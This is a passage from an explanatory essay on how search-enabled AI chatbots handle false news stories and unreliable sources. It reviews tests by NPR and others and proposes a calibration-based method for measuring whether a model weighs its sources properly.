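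NPR separately compared chatbots and AI summaries with ordinary search results, counting only complete failures to challenge the false story. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search results, and AI summaries failed more often.

AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at roughly the same rate as the search engines listed them, so the chatbots' advantage doesn't seem to come simply from avoiding propaganda sites. Some replies openly assessed how reliable their sources were. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. But sources could still mislead the chatbots. Claude's failed replies cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful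 ones.

A model can also express the right doubt too late in its reply. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the story came from a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end, so many readers would have taken in the story first. A year earlier, a NewsGuard audit had found chatbots mistaking Russian imitations for long-established publications, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes.

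The test covered only 180 replies, from six chatbots answering 30 questions each, and Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. A more serious limit is that every story was false, so a chatbot that denied every surprising political event would have scored very well. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" has the same form as WIRED's question about Venezuela, which ChatGPT answered in January with a flat denial. That denial would have been a good way to begin debunking the story if Maduro had still been in Caracas. The test therefore shows that chatbots with search can reject false stories, but not that they can distinguish them from true ones.

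A model's success also depends on what else a search can find. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A false claim about an obscure medicine, which no fact-checker has examined, would be a harder test than one about a famous monastery.

### Which positions gain from these results

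The results give mixed support for having models weigh each source by its reliability. Models often have the information they need to do this. For example, GPT-OSS-120B could usually identify which facts might change, and ChatGPT could point out that a figure came from state media. But models use this information inconsistently, and they also respond to tone and position, which provide little or no evidence. Asking them to weigh their sources isn't enough, and the training that Li and colleagues tried helped only partly.

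The results on fixed facts give an argument for having models keep well-founded knowledge. Models gave up correct birthplaces after reading one short passage, and a rule protecting such facts would have prevented many of these errors. Prompting the models to consider whether facts change wasn't enough to make them apply this rule, so developers would have to train them to do it. Developers would also have to exclude facts about who holds power from the rule, or models would produce more denials like the one in January.

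*ClashEval* supports following documents that someone has already checked, since models rarely kept a wrong answer when the passage was right. On the open web, propagandists rely on this same tendency to follow documents.

Some people think that whether a model should trust a document over its own beliefs depends on what the user asks. On this view, these weaknesses in judging reliability matter when a patient asks what limit is safe, but not when she asks only what her leaflet says.

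### How to measure whether a model weighs its sources

Most of these experiments measured how often a model followed a source. To test whether a model weighs sources well, researchers need to compare how much each source changes the model's beliefs with how much it should. They could build a collection of documents in which each type of source has a known error rate, tell the model those rates or let it learn them from examples, and record the probabilities it assigns to claims before and after it reads a document.

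Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the document's answer a 20% chance before reading it. If the document comes from a source that is right 90% of the time on such questions, the probability should rise to about 69%. If the source is right only 60% of the time, it should rise to about 27%. A model that moved to 69% in both cases would be ignoring reliability. Researchers could then present the same claim first or last, in a formal or an emotional tone, and with a genuine or a copied letterhead. Tone and position shouldn't affect the model's probability, and the letterhead should count for less the more common forgeries are.

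The questions should include facts that can't change, facts that could have changed but didn't, and facts that did change. Each should come with both true and false documents. For recent events, researchers could mix real surprises with invented ones on the same day. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed that testing this quickly is feasible in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, where they asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026.

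Finally, the researchers should record whether a chatbot searched and which pages it received, then give the same pages to every model. Without that record, a wrong answer about Maduro could mean that the chatbot never searched, searched and found nothing useful, or read accurate reports and didn't believe them. Each failure needs a different remedy, and only the last is a failure to recognize a reliable source.
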